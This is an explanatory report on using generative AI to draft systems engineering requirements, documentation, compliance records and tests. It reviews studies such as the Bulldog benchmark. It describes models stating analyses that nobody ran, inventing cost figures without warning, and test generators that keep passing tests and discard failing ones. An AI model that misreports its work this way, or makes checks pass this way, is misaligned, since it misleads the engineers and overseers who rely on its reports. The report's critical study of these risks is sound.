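# Over-reliance on generative AI in systems engineering: time saved on documents and tests, and the risks to verification and oversight

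## Systems engineering documents and what generative AI does with them

Systems engineering is the discipline of specifying, integrating and verifying a complex system across its technical fields and over its whole life. An aircraft or an insulin pump combines mechanics, electronics and software from many teams, and systems engineers are responsible for making the parts work together. They do much of this work through documents such as requirements, specifications, test cases, trace tables, safety arguments and compliance records. Engineering software companies now sell tools that draft these documents with generative AI, usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text to generate text. A draft takes seconds and reads well, but how useful that speed is depends on what the document is for.

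### From a need to a compliance record

An invented example is a controller that protects a steam vessel in a factory by opening a relief valve when the pressure climbs too high. The plant's owner needs to keep the vessel from bursting without having an operator watch the gauge all night. The engineers first write a document describing how the plant will use the controller from day to day, which NASA calls the concept of operations in the glossary of its systems engineering handbook. From it they write requirements, which are binding, verifiable statements of what the system must do or be. One of them, R-12, reads: "The controller shall open the relief valve within 200 milliseconds of the vessel pressure reaching 10 bar."

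In the design, a sensor measures the pressure, a small processor reads the sensor, and the valve springs open when the processor cuts its current. The engineers allot 20 of the 200 milliseconds to the sensor, 40 to the processor and 120 to the valve, leaving 20 to spare. The valve's supplier thus receives a requirement that the owner never stated, that the valve must open within 120 milliseconds of losing current. Engineers call this a derived requirement, because it arises from the design.

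For showing that a product meets a requirement, NASA recognises four methods: test, mathematical analysis, inspection and demonstration in use. The team chooses a test for R-12 and numbers it T-31. The procedure is to mount the controller on a rig, raise the pressure steadily through 10 bar, and measure the time from the moment a calibrated gauge reads 10 bar until the valve is open. The team repeats this ten times, and every run must stay within 200 milliseconds. (Testers call the rule that decides which result counts as correct the test oracle.)

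The valve takes 260 milliseconds on the fourth run. NASA's guidance for such a discrepancy is to stop, write a report and find out whether the product or the test procedure is at fault. The engineers find a sticking valve, the supplier replaces it, and the team repeats the whole test. The slowest run now takes 170 milliseconds. A row in the compliance record then links R-12 to T-31, the measured time, the closed discrepancy report and the name of the engineer who signed. The same row may later serve as evidence in an assurance argument, a structured case that the controller is safe.

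### The V-model, verification and validation

Engineers often draw this sequence as a letter V. SEBoK's *Vee (V) Model (glossary)* (2025), which takes its definition from Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz, starts the V with user needs at the upper left and ends it with a user-validated system at the upper right. Engineers turn needs into requirements and then a detailed design down the left side, build and code at the bottom, and assemble the parts up the right side, checking each level against its counterpart on the left. The V-model has no single inventor. It probably dates to the 1960s, according to O'Reilly's *The V‐Model*, which also describes a software version that Barry Boehm published in 1979.

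Formal reviews separate the stages. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, lists a system requirements review before detailed design begins, then a preliminary and a critical design review. After the critical design review, the project releases the designs that people build from. If reviewers miss a wrong number in the requirements review, the designers will design to it and the testers will test against it.

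NASA defines verification as proof that the product meets each "shall" statement. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its purpose in the environment where people will use it. Suppose a safety inspector, worried about corrosion, lowered the vessel's permitted pressure to 9 bar last year and nobody told the engineers. The controller still opens the valve 170 milliseconds after the pressure reaches 10 bar, so it passes verification of R-12, but the vessel can exceed its safe limit every night. Only validation can expose the error, because the new limit is in a letter at the plant and not in the project's files.

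An LLM that drafts or checks R-12 from those files lacks the same information as the engineers, unless somebody supplies the letter. Software can quickly compare one text with another, but people who know the plant need to judge whether the text fits it. Levy and Winokur (2026) observe that assessing and validating requirements still depend heavily on expert judgment.

### Traceability

Traceability means recorded links from each need to its requirements, design, tests and results, usually kept in a table called a traceability matrix. Engineers should be able to follow requirement R-12 forward to a design element and a test, and follow any piece of the design back to a requirement that justifies it. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, explains that a requirement with an empty test cell has no test, and that an "orphan" design element has no parent requirement,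 so the team must either justify it or question why it exists.

The links become useful when something changes. Once the inspector's letter arrives and R-12 drops from 10 bar to 9, the engineers can use the matrix to trace the change to the software threshold, test T-31, the operating manual and a compliance record that is no longer true.

But a filled cell shows only that a person or program asserted a link between R-12 and T-31. If T-31 actually measures how fast the valve closes, the matrix looks complete even though R-12 has no test. This problem is older than AI, but a tool that can fill a thousand cells in a minute makes it worse.

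### How an LLM produces an engineering document

An LLM generates text one fragment at a time; a fragment may be a word or part of one. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment from the text so far, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats the computation. Training on very large amounts of text sets those probabilities, so the output follows the patterns of the documents in that text. *Generative AI for Requirements Engineering* (Cheng, Husen and colleagues, 2024), a review of 105 articles, lists "domain-appropriate formatting and terminology" among the characteristics of such output.

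If asked for a verification summary of the controller, an LLM might write, "Worst-case analysis confirms an opening time of 185 milliseconds at an ambient temperature of 60 °C." When an engineer writes that sentence, it normally means that a calculation exists, since writing it without one would be misconduct. Reviewers have therefore come to treat such wording as a sign that the work was done. An LLM can generate the same sentence even if nobody has done the calculation. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) lists "fluent but factually incorrect" statements among the basic risks of LLMs in this field, because an undetected one can compromise a design or a compliance file.

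Some current products connect the model to a database, a calculator or a simulator, so an analysis described in the model's summary may really have been run. The evidence is the simulator's log with its inputs, which a reviewer can open and use to repeat the analysis. The summary adds nothing to that evidence. IBM gives engineers a related warning, "Anthropomorphisms are dangerous", in its conference slides *AI in high trust engineering* (2025).

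Another difficulty is that generative AI may respond differently to the same prompt. PTC, which makes engineering software, warns of this in a help page titled *Considerations When Using the Codebeamer AI Assistants*. Cheng and colleagues found that reproducibility was a major concern in 52.4% of the articles they reviewed. Those articles date from 2019 to 2024 and mostly concern models that developers have since replaced, but PTC's warning applies to a product now on sale.

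### The main uses

Otten and colleagues describe possible uses of LLMs in every phase of the V-model. Most of them come down to four kinds of work.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who normally reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting requirements | Notes on needs, regulations, existing requirements | New or reworded requirements | Systems engineers and stakeholders, then the requirements review |
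| Writing and updating documentation | Design documents, models, a proposed change | Manuals, summaries, lists of affected items | The engineer responsible for the subject |
| Deriving tests | A requirement and some project context | Test conditions, steps, expected results | Test engineers and quality assurance |
| Checking compliance | Documents, test evidence and a set of rules | Lists of gaps, draft compliance records | Quality assurance, and a certifying authority where the product needs one |

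The product descriptions below come from the vendors. They cover what the tools are for but include no independent measure of how well they work.

SPEC Innovations offers a function that generates new requirements from a chosen requirement and its siblings, the requirements beside it in the hierarchy. Given R-12, such a tool might generate "The controller shall close the relief valve when the vessel pressure falls below 9.5 bar." The sentence has the right form, and a real controller would need something like it. But the 9.5 bar figure has no source, and a reviewer has to notice that.

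According to PTC's *Requirement Assistant*, the company's assistant tests the wording of requirements against rules from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, and rewrites them to fix common faults. The tool does not cover every rule, and PTC recommends that users check requirements against the remaining rules themselves. In its January 2026 press release, PTC (2026) promised clearer requirements "with less dependence on expert review". The company's help page, however, makes users responsible for reviewing all content and tells them to involve a qualified individual before any critical use. An engineering manager who has seen only the press release could easily plan for too little review.

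Documentation work often begins with a change. In an example from Altium's *Introducing Agentic Requirements Engineering*, a customer wants 30% more flight time from a drone. The engineer asks the assistant which requirements need another look, and it returns a prioritised list with explanations. Such a list could save hours of searching, but it can also omit a requirement, and an omission is harder to notice than a wrong entry. The assistant in Altium's *Agentic Engineering* answers questions and also accepts requests to create, change or delete requirements.

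PTC's *Generating the Test Case with AI Test Case Assistant 1.1* describes the full procedure for creating a test. The engineer selects a requirement, and the LLM generates a list of conditions to test. The engineer picks one, and the tool proposes a standard technique. For R-12, a likely choice is boundary value analysis, which tests the edges of a range, here pressures just below and just above 10 bar. The tool then fills in the name, the steps and the expected result of each step. The engineer can edit or delete every field. When the engineer saves the test, the tool marks it as "Influenced by AI". This helps with a problem raised by Otten and colleagues, that it is hard to tell who wrote what once human and machine text look alike. PTC assumes in its instructions that the engineer has reviewed the steps before saving, but describes no way to confirm this. PTC's *Codebeamer AI 1.1 has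 released* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company added support for GPT-5 and a notice that tells users when the source requirement has changed.

According to Otten and colleagues, compliance checking includes aligning documents with regulations and gathering evidence that a product is ready for release. NASA describes certification as an audit of the body of evidence from verification and other work. The limits of text matter most in this task. A model that reads the controller's compliance record can detect that R-12 has no test result, but it cannot determine from the record alone whether the gauge on the rig was in calibration on the morning of a test.

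Vendors are also giving the tools more freedom to act. IBM (2025) announced the first version of its Engineering AI Hub, for release in October 2025, with the design principle "AI recommends, human decides". According to IBM (2026), the June 2026 version lets AI assistants create and update linked requirements, tests and models, and run multi-step workflows. IBM points to its existing permissions and access controls as the safeguard, but these limit who may change R-12 and do not check whether the new number is right.

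### Over-reliance, automation bias and how to measure errors

Neither PTC's press release nor IBM's June announcement gives an error rate, which engineers need to decide how much to check a draft. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or checking it less than its error rate and the consequences of an error warrant. An engineer who copies an AI-generated pressure limit into R-12 without reading it has relied on the tool too much, even if the limit is correct.

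Many uses of LLMs are justified. If an LLM reformats the controller's parts list and an engineer compares a sample of rows with the original, any remaining error can probably be fixed with a phone call. Checking the valve's opening pressure that lightly would be reckless. An engineer may also reasonably check less when a later, independent step, such as a test on the rig, would catch the error. This does not apply if the same model wrote the test from the same faulty requirement.

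Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated aid and neglect information that contradicts it or that it leaves out. For example, an assistant lists five documents that the change from 10 to 9 bar affects. The engineer updates all five but never looks for a sixth, the instruction card on the wall beside the vessel. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Others can be a deadline, even for someone who distrusts the tool, or a lack of the knowledge needed to check it.

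To put numbers on errors, researchers borrow three measures from information retrieval. Suppose the controller's specification contains 20 defects. A reviewer, human or AI, flags 15 items, and 12 of them are real defects. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real: 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Recall is the share of real defects that the reviewer found: 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

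F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

F1 gives false alarms and missed defects equal weight, which engineers seldom do. A second reviewer who flags 27 items and finds 16 real defects has an F1 of about 0.68, almost the same as the first reviewer's. But the second reviewer raises 11 false alarms instead of three and misses four defects instead of eight. For a pressure vessel, most engineers would choose the second reviewer and accept the extra reading. All three measures also require a true list of the 20 defects. In practice, experts draw up that list, so if a reviewer finds a defect they overlooked, it counts as a false alarm.

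## Generated requirements compared with experts' work

Researchers judge how well an LLM writes requirements by comparing its output with a document that experts wrote for the same system, or by asking people to rate both. They cannot use precision and recall, because those measures need a list of known defects and a newly drafted requirement comes without one. Raters have often favoured the LLM, but close comparison with an expert document has revealed faults that a rater could easily miss.

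*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison within systems engineering. The study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a model listed only as Claude. Developers had replaced all three by the time the paper appeared in February.

### The Bulldog benchmark

Bulldog is a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that finds and neutralises threats such as landmines. Faculty at the US Defense Acquisition University invented it to teach systems engineering. A team of systems engineers wrote its documents, including a capability description document, which states what the users need before anyone chooses a design.

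Topcu and colleagues divided the documents into about 52 passages of one or two paragraphs each. For each passage, they wrote a prompt asking for the same content and treated the experts' version as the correct answer. Every prompt included the same background text, which described the vehicle and three missions and told the model to write as a systems engineer with over 30 years of defence experience. The models received each prompt separately, without their earlier answers. The researchers did not fine-tune the models (train them further on specialised documents) because they wanted to test them as many engineers use them.

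They also tried three styles of prompt. The plainest prompt about transporting the vehicle by rail asked for a threshold (the minimum acceptable value) and an objective (the value hoped for). A more specific prompt also asked for a brief rationale explaining the benefit to the soldier. The most specific also limited the answer to four sentences. Three models and three styles gave nine sets of 52 answers.

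### What the MAUVE score measures

To compare the sets with the experts' text, the researchers used MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text resemble each other. Roughly, the program sorts all the passages into clusters of similar text and works out what share of each collection falls into each cluster. Call the experts' shares P and the model's shares Q. The gap between them is measurable as a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

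KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two clusters, short passages and long ones. If 80% of the experts' passages are short but only 10% of the model's are, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If 80% of the model's passages are short too, the divergence is zero. MAUVE compares each collection with blends of the two, so it penalises both text that experts would be unlikely to write and expert-like text that the model fails to produce. Its score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical.

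| Style of prompt | Claude | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Content specified | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Content and length specified | 0.993 | 0.975 | 0.914 |

Asking for more specific content barely changed the scores, but limiting the length raised them from near zero to above 0.9. The background text given to the models had included the instruction to "be verbose", and one request for a brief answer had produced five paragraphs, so the earlier sets differed from the experts' passages in length, whatever their content. The researchers took each length limit from the corresponding expert passage, which an engineer drafting a new document would not have.

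The jump in scores is weak evidence for Topcu and colleagues' interpretation that only an expert, who already knows what the answer should cover, can direct the model well. The decisive addition was a sentence limit, which a novice could also add.

A high MAUVE score also doesn't show that the content is correct. Two passages with similar wording can easily land in the same cluster even if one puts the vehicle's price at $0.60 million and the other at $383 million. Claude's set, which scored highest, contained the $383 million price. The researchers stress that MAUVE measures similarity, not quality. It also requires at least 50 passages, and preferably well over 100, so a ranking of the three models based on 52 means little.

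### Premature requirements, unsubstantiated estimates and overspecification

The researchers then compared Claude's best-scoring set with the experts' text. Two people with different professional backgrounds independently marked where the answers differed and whether their content could be traced to the prompt. A third person combined the findings into three failure modes, and the team looked for counterexamples before reporting them.

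**Premature requirements definition** means fixing a solution when the document should only describe the problem. For the environmental attribute, the experts required the vehicle to comply with US environmental regulations and with the treaties the country has signed. Claude generated a requirement that the vehicle operate from −20 to +60 °C and in sandstorms, rain, snow, fog and "adverse weather". The requirement gives no source for the temperatures and sets no limits for sand or fog, and nobody can test for "adverse weather". A team that accepts such a list may also assume it is complete and overlook conditions it omits, such as salt water.

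The set included 35 prompts of this kind, and more than half of the answers contained unsupported "shall" statements. These statements set binding limits with no analysis, standard or mission to justify them. The word "shall" is not itself a fault, since the experts also used it in their passages on cost and transport. The environmental example is less serious than it first appears, because "environmental" can mean protecting the surroundings or surviving them. Topcu and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's interpretation fits the Defense Department's own definition.

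Claude's answer in their communications example is harder to excuse. According to the background text, the vehicle must keep a laser on an enemy vehicle for 5 to 10 seconds while an AC-130 gunship sets up its attack. The experts set limits of 10 seconds, ideally 5, for passing on the target data and 10 seconds, ideally 3, for contacting the gunship. Claude's answer omits the gunship. It requires unmanned platforms to exchange data over 10 km, ideally 50 km, and neither distance appears in the background text. Engineers could meet that requirement with a 50 km radio and still contact the gunship too late.

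**Unsubstantiated estimates** are numbers without any calculation behind them. The clearest examples are two costs, here with the objective in brackets.

| | Experts | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one vehicle | $0.60M ($0.50M) | $383M ($351M) |
| Ownership cost of the whole fleet | $3,500M ($3,000M) | $25M ($15M) |

Claude's vehicle costs about 640 times as much as the experts' vehicle, but its fleet costs 1/140 as much as theirs. For comparison, the researchers put the price of an M1 Abrams tank at about $15 million.

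A reviewer could find the error without the experts' figures. The ownership cost covers buying and running the whole fleet, so it cannot be lower than the price of one vehicle. Claude's ownership cost of $25 million is only about a fifteenth of the generated vehicle price of $383 million. The experts' two figures are compatible, because $3,500 million would buy about 5,800 vehicles at $0.60 million each, and a smaller fleet would leave money to operate it for 15 years. The two generated costs use different price years, but that cannot explain such a large gap.

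The test was harsh in some respects. Because the prompts ran separately, Claude could not see its own unit cost when it generated the fleet cost. A tool that drafts the whole document at once might produce consistent figures, but they could be just as baseless. The background text also contained no prices, yet the prompt required specific values. An engineer in that position would ask for data or say that the estimate was impossible, and Topcu and colleagues mainly object that Claude did neither. It supplied the fiscal year, the threshold and the objective in the expected format, with no warning about the numbers.

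A vehicle that costs more than a fighter jet should at least make a reviewer question the price. The range of −20 to +60 °C is more likely to pass review, because it is plausible and no other figure in the document contradicts it.

**Overspecification** means adding demands that nobody asked for, often in a form that nobody can meet or verify. For logistics, the experts chose operational availability, the share of time the vehicle is ready for use, and required more than 0.80, ideally more than 0.95. They also explained how to calculate it:

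availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time + logistics delay)

With averages of 90 hours between failures, 4 hours of repair and 6 hours of waiting for parts, availability is 90/100, or 0.90.

Claude instead generated a requirement for at least 96 hours of operation without resupply, and ideally 336. It cited the same three averages in its rationale but did not connect them to either number. A vehicle that runs for 96 hours, breaks down and waits 24 days for a part would meet the 96-hour threshold but would be available only about 14% of the time.

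Claude's answer on force protection was impossible to verify. Ideally, the vehicle had to "prevent and mitigate loss of all protected items", including loss from accidents, natural disasters and disease. The experts required the vehicle to detect mines with a probability above 0.95, ideally above 0.99, which testers can measure by burying dummy mines and counting how many the vehicle finds.

### Tasks the model did well, and the limits of the study

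Claude followed formatting instructions reliably enough to be useful, expanded acronyms correctly for the military context and summarised the background well. The researchers judged its paragraph on how the vehicle would help a joint force commander passable compared with the experts' version. These tasks mainly involve rearranging information from the prompt or common knowledge in the field. The researchers call the successes sporadic and suggest that such models may suit summarising, editorial clean-up, consistency checks and rewording requirements to a fixed pattern.

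Classifying the generated requirements depended heavily on judgement, as one success shows. The experts required the vehicle to fit into standard shipping containers, while Claude listed ships, trains, a C-17 transport aircraft and a CH-53K helicopter as carriers. Topcu and colleagues considered this a helpful suggestion because each carrier exposes the vehicle to different vibration and shocks. But the generated sentence uses "must", so a stricter reader could have classified it as a premature requirement.

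The study uses one benchmark, a fictional vehicle in one branch of engineering. The team closely read only the set with the highest MAUVE score, so the study does not compare failures between models. Apart from the count for premature requirements, it gives no failure rates. The markers knew that an LLM had written the answers, and nobody marked a second set of expert documents in the same way to see how often experts make these mistakes. The researchers accept that people, especially novices, make all three mistakes.

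They also ran each prompt only once per model and treated the output as stable. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025), a related study from Virginia Tech, casts doubt on that assumption. ChatGPT's answers varied greatly between parallel runs when it was asked to identify a system's stakeholders. Another run of the Bulldog prompts might have produced a sensible unit cost or a different absurd one.

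Engineers can therefore use the three failure modes as a checklist for reviewing drafts, but they cannot learn from the study how often to expect them, especially from a current model. Topcu and colleagues expected unsubstantiated estimates and overspecification to be hard to fix, and premature requirements to be perhaps slightly easier.

### Studies that favour generated requirements or find mixed results

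Most of the more favourable research concerns ordinary software. It often relies on user stories, which are short requirements such as "As a parent, I want to enrol my children so that they can attend camp." User stories rarely contain physical limits or costs, so a model has fewer numbers to invent.

Hymel and Johnson (2025) report one of the clearest results in favor of an LLM in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*. Both work for Crowdbotics, the software company that sponsored the research. They collected written software ideas from 50 people. GPT-4 turned each idea into a list of features from a single prompt, while a freelancer from the Upwork marketplace had an hour to do the same and could not ask questions. The 50 people then rated how well each list matched their idea from 1 to 10, without knowing who or what had written it. GPT-4 averaged 8.45 and the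 freelancers 7.35, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Each list cost about six cents from GPT-4 and $100 from a freelancer.

The person who had the idea is a good judge of whether a list matches it, and their ratings come closer to validation than a similarity score does. But the prompt told GPT-4 to produce at least 40 items, whereas the freelancers' minimum was 20, and the GPT-4 lists were about five items longer on average. GPT-4's list was also always "Document 01", so the order may have affected the ratings. Requirements work normally involves weeks of conversation with the client, which the freelancers could not have. Nobody checked whether the features were feasible or contradicted one another.

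In *LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, on the company's website, Hymel (2025) adds that the AI documents were "10.2% more complete on average". Hymel and Johnson's paper does not support this. Participants rated completeness on a three-step scale, and the ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.877). The 10.2% refers only to how many documents received the middle rating, "fairly complete".

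In *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, Pasquale, Ragone and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 on real documents from Fincons, an IT consultancy. Between June and September 2024, they gave the models two presentations and a set of meeting minutes that the company's analysts had used for a feature of its digital rights software. They compared the generated specifications with the analysts' own, checking whether the user stories covered the same content and met published quality criteria. They also interviewed an experienced analyst from the project. They conclude that the models save time and standardise documents, but that the results depend heavily on the input and often need human revision.

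Information can be lost before drafting begins. The models first had to summarise the source documents and were told to leave out details such as dates, locations and countries, although the feature is meant to track where and when a film may be shown. If a summary omits a detail, neither the model nor a reviewer who reads only the summary can put it back into the specification.

*Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, using ten models including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In an earlier experiment, 30 students had interviewed a fictitious customer about software for a summer camp and then written user stories. The researchers replaced the students with LLMs, running each model 30 times, which produced 14,540 stories. They compared these with the students' stories and with 53 written by experts.

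The LLMs covered far more of the experts' stories than the students did. The best two models matched 96% of them and the students 53%. Two stories counted as a match if they scored at least 0.80 on an automatic measure of similar meaning; in a sample of such pairs, human readers agreed that 72.5% meant the same thing. With a stricter cut-off of 0.85, the best model still matched 89%, while the students fell to 15%. However, another LLM played the customer and answered questions from the experts' 53 stories, so the models were recovering an existing list by asking for it. A real customer has no such list and may not know about the inspector's letter that changes a pressure limit.

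To assess quality, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus score every story from 1 (unacceptable) to 3 (good) on five criteria, including clear language and a clear rationale. They counted a story as rejected if it scored 1 on any criterion.

| Author of the stories | Average score | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.78 | 9.4% |
| Students | 2.70 | 14.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.78 | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.81 | 19.2% |
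| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 33.2% |
| GPT-4 | 2.48 | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.23 | 77.3% |

Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on average than the experts, but its rejection rate was twice theirs. The rejection rate matters more for engineering documents, because one unacceptable requirement can cause trouble even if the others are good. Good structure was not a reliable sign of good content either. A separate program that checks structure found defects in only 2.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories, the lowest rate of any model, but a third of the model's stories failed on content.

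These rates also need caution. Claude 3 Opus judged all the stories, including its own, which had the lowest rejection rate among the models. Its scores had agreed closely with the researchers' on a trial set of 153 stories, but the calculation ignored disagreements between "acceptable" and "good". The scoring rules also give a 1 to any story that neither states nor implies a reason. GPT-4's stories averaged only 1.54 for clear rationale, so many of its rejections may come from a missing reason, which an engineer who knows the purpose can add in seconds. None of the five criteria covers whether the customer needs the feature.

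Specialists rating small samples have sometimes favoured generated requirements and sometimes human-written ones. In *ReqInOne* (2025), experts rated five selected requirements from each document and preferred those from a purpose-built tool running Llama 3 to human-written ones. With GPT-4o, the same tool produced some requirements containing untestable words such as "user-friendly" and "appropriate". In *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026), two specialists rated four documents and gave the lowest marks to the one that people had produced together without AI. This is very limited evidence, because there was only one document per method. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025), requirements engineers mostly preferred the human versions, chiefly for relevance and correctness, but sometimes favoured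 the generated ones when the user's review stated the need clearly.

Correctness is easier to check when the model has something definite to work from. *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026) used an LLM to write requirements for existing software, and people then checked each requirement against the code. Seven of the 114 requirements (6.1%) described something the code did not do. The rate was 1.8% for Mattermost, a large and long-maintained program, and 10.3% for student projects, although the authors caution that seven errors are too few to generalise from. The task also avoids the main difficulty of the Bulldog test, deciding what a future product should do, because the software already exists.

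### Evidence from newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Bulldog comparison with a current model. Quattrocchi and colleagues published in May 2026 but used models from 2024 or earlier.

*Agent4RE* (2026) gets closer with GPT-5, in a system that drafts a software specification and then revises it. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, gave the specifications a perfect 4.0 and slightly preferred the version that GPT-5 had revised without human help. Human evaluators preferred the version revised with human feedback and gave it 3.29 out of 4, compared with 2.22 and 2.87 for two simpler methods. A team relying on the automatic judge would have chosen the other version, and the perfect score would have suggested that it needed no more work.

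Topcu and several co-authors have since tested newer models as reviewers of requirements, a use the Bulldog paper had suggested. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) found that later generations were not consistently better, and that the models almost always missed problems of necessity and correctness. An unneeded 96-hour limit is a problem of necessity, and a price of $383 million is one of correctness.

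## Tests written by AI: what they catch and miss

A test can still catch a wrong number that every reviewer missed. The engineers found the controller's sticking valve because the time limit in their test came from requirement R-12, not from the controller. An LLM can generate a test from a requirement, from existing code or from both, and the choice strongly affects which faults the test can reveal.

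### Generating tests from requirements and from code

A test has two parts. The test prefix sets up a situation, for example by raising the pressure to 8.3 bar, and the test oracle checks whether the result is correct. A generated test can miss a fault because its prefix never triggers the faulty behaviour, or because its oracle accepts a wrong result.

An LLM can generate tests from requirements without the source code. *LLMCFG-TGen* (2025) describes a method in which an LLM converts a use case, a written account of how someone uses the system, into a graph of all the ways events can unfold. The LLM then turns each path through the graph into a detailed test case. A graph for the controller would have one path where the valve opens and another where it stays shut. It might also have a path for a failed sensor, a case that a hurried engineer could forget.

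In code-based generation, a tool gives the model a function, or a recent change to one, and asks for tests that run it. Code avoids the vagueness often found in requirements, and the tool can run each test immediately to see whether it works. The usual purpose is regression testing, which checks that later changes have not broken existing behaviour. Recording the code's current behaviour is a reasonable way to do this if the code is correct.

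According to *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a research roadmap, 75% of LLM-based methods for generating test oracles include the program under test in the prompt, while 30% include a specification.

### A test that confirms a fault

Suppose a smaller vessel in the same factory has its own requirement: "The controller shall open the relief valve when the vessel pressure exceeds 8.0 bar." The programmer types 8.5 by mistake:

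```
def valve_should_open(pressure_bar):
    if pressure_bar > 8.5:
        return True
    return False
```

An LLM given only this function has no information about the 8.0. It would probably generate tests on either side of 8.5, with expected results that match the code.

| Vessel pressure | Valve with the faulty code | Expected result, from the code | Expected result, from the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
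| 7.9 bar | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| 8.3 bar | Closed | Closed | Open |
| 8.6 bar | Open | Open | Open |

The tests written from the code all pass, and together they run every line of the function. An engineer who sees only the results could enter a pass in the compliance record. The test written from the requirement exposes the mistake by failing at 8.3 bar, but it would have passed if it had tried only 5 and 12 bar.

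The code-based test also causes trouble when someone corrects the error. When the programmer changes 8.5 to 8.0, the valve correctly opens at 8.3 bar and the test fails. An engineer who trusts the test may put the fault back. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey of the field, had already warned that generated tests could obstruct repairs in this way.

### What coverage and mutation scores measure

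Code coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run, often counted in lines. It reveals gaps well, because a line that no test runs has not been tested. But it gives no information about the oracle. A test that ran the valve function at 8.3 and 8.6 bar and never checked the answers would also have 100% coverage.

The mutation score comes closer to measuring whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small planted fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests detect a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

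mutation score = mutants detected / mutants planted

Suppose the tool makes four mutants of the valve function. It changes "greater than" to "less than", 8.5 to 9.5, "True" to "False", and "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The code-based tests at 8.3 and 8.6 bar detect the first three. They miss the last, which differs from the original only at exactly 8.5 bar, so the score is 75%. Adding a test at 8.5 bar that expects a closed valve raises the score to 100%.

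A mutation score measures how well tests detect changes to the code, not whether the code is correct. Tests can score well even if the code opens a valve half a bar too late. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and they lower the score unless someone removes them from the count.

*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Gan, 2026), a survey of research up to September 2026, treats higher coverage, agreement with a reference program and detection of a requirements violation as different kinds of evidence, and only the last would expose the 8.5.

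### Whether generated oracles follow the code or the intention

In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) showed models Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. In some cases, they planted a fault in the code but left the correct expected result in the test. A model that judged by the intended behaviour would accept the test whether or not the code was faulty.

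The models accepted fewer correct tests when the code was faulty. With the fullest prompt, which included documentation, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct tests when shown correct code and 47% when shown faulty code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might contain bugs did not change the pattern. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, which accepted 92% with correct code and 65% with faulty code. This larger drop suggests that better models may not fix the problem by themselves.

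When the researchers replaced descriptive names of tests and variables with meaningless ones, accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. A name such as "opens_above_8_bar" gives the model some information about what the code was meant to do, which the faulty code itself lacks.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) more directly measured the faults that generated tests found. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short Python tasks. The researchers kept solutions that gave wrong answers but passed at least half of the reference tests. For each task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults were fairly hard to find. They then had models generate tests for the faulty programs under different conditions.

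Tests generated from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, they detected about 14%. Giving the model both the description and the code was also worse than giving it the description alone, by 9 to 18 percentage points depending on the model. Once the code was in the prompt, adding the description made no statistically significant difference.

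Line coverage barely reflected the problem, averaging above 95% for every model, whether it wrote tests from the description alone or after being given the faulty code. The number of tests was no better a guide. A prompting method that made Claude Haiku 4.5 check its own work produced almost twice as many tests as prompting with the description alone, but those tests found fewer faults.

The description-only tests detected more faults than the others, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. This suggests that their advantage came from more accurate expected results and not from better inputs, although the researchers did not directly measure whether the expected results were correct. The advantage remained when the researchers deliberately made the descriptions vague, which matters for systems engineers because they rarely have perfect requirements.

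Still, 25% is low, partly because the faults chosen were hard, so it does not predict how many a team would find in its own code. The tasks were also short functions with no sensors, timing or hardware. The comparison between 25% and 14% is more informative than either number alone, and it supports the easy precaution of generating tests from the requirement in a fresh session, before the model receives any code.

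### Tools that discard failing tests

Many test generators run each new test on the existing code and keep it only if it passes, because investigating every failure would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that about half of generated tests fail, probably in most cases because the model produced a wrong expected result.

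But if the code opens the valve at 8.5 bar, this filter removes the correct test at 8.3 bar and keeps the wrong one. A generator that deletes or rewrites a failing test treats the test as wrong without the investigation that NASA calls for.

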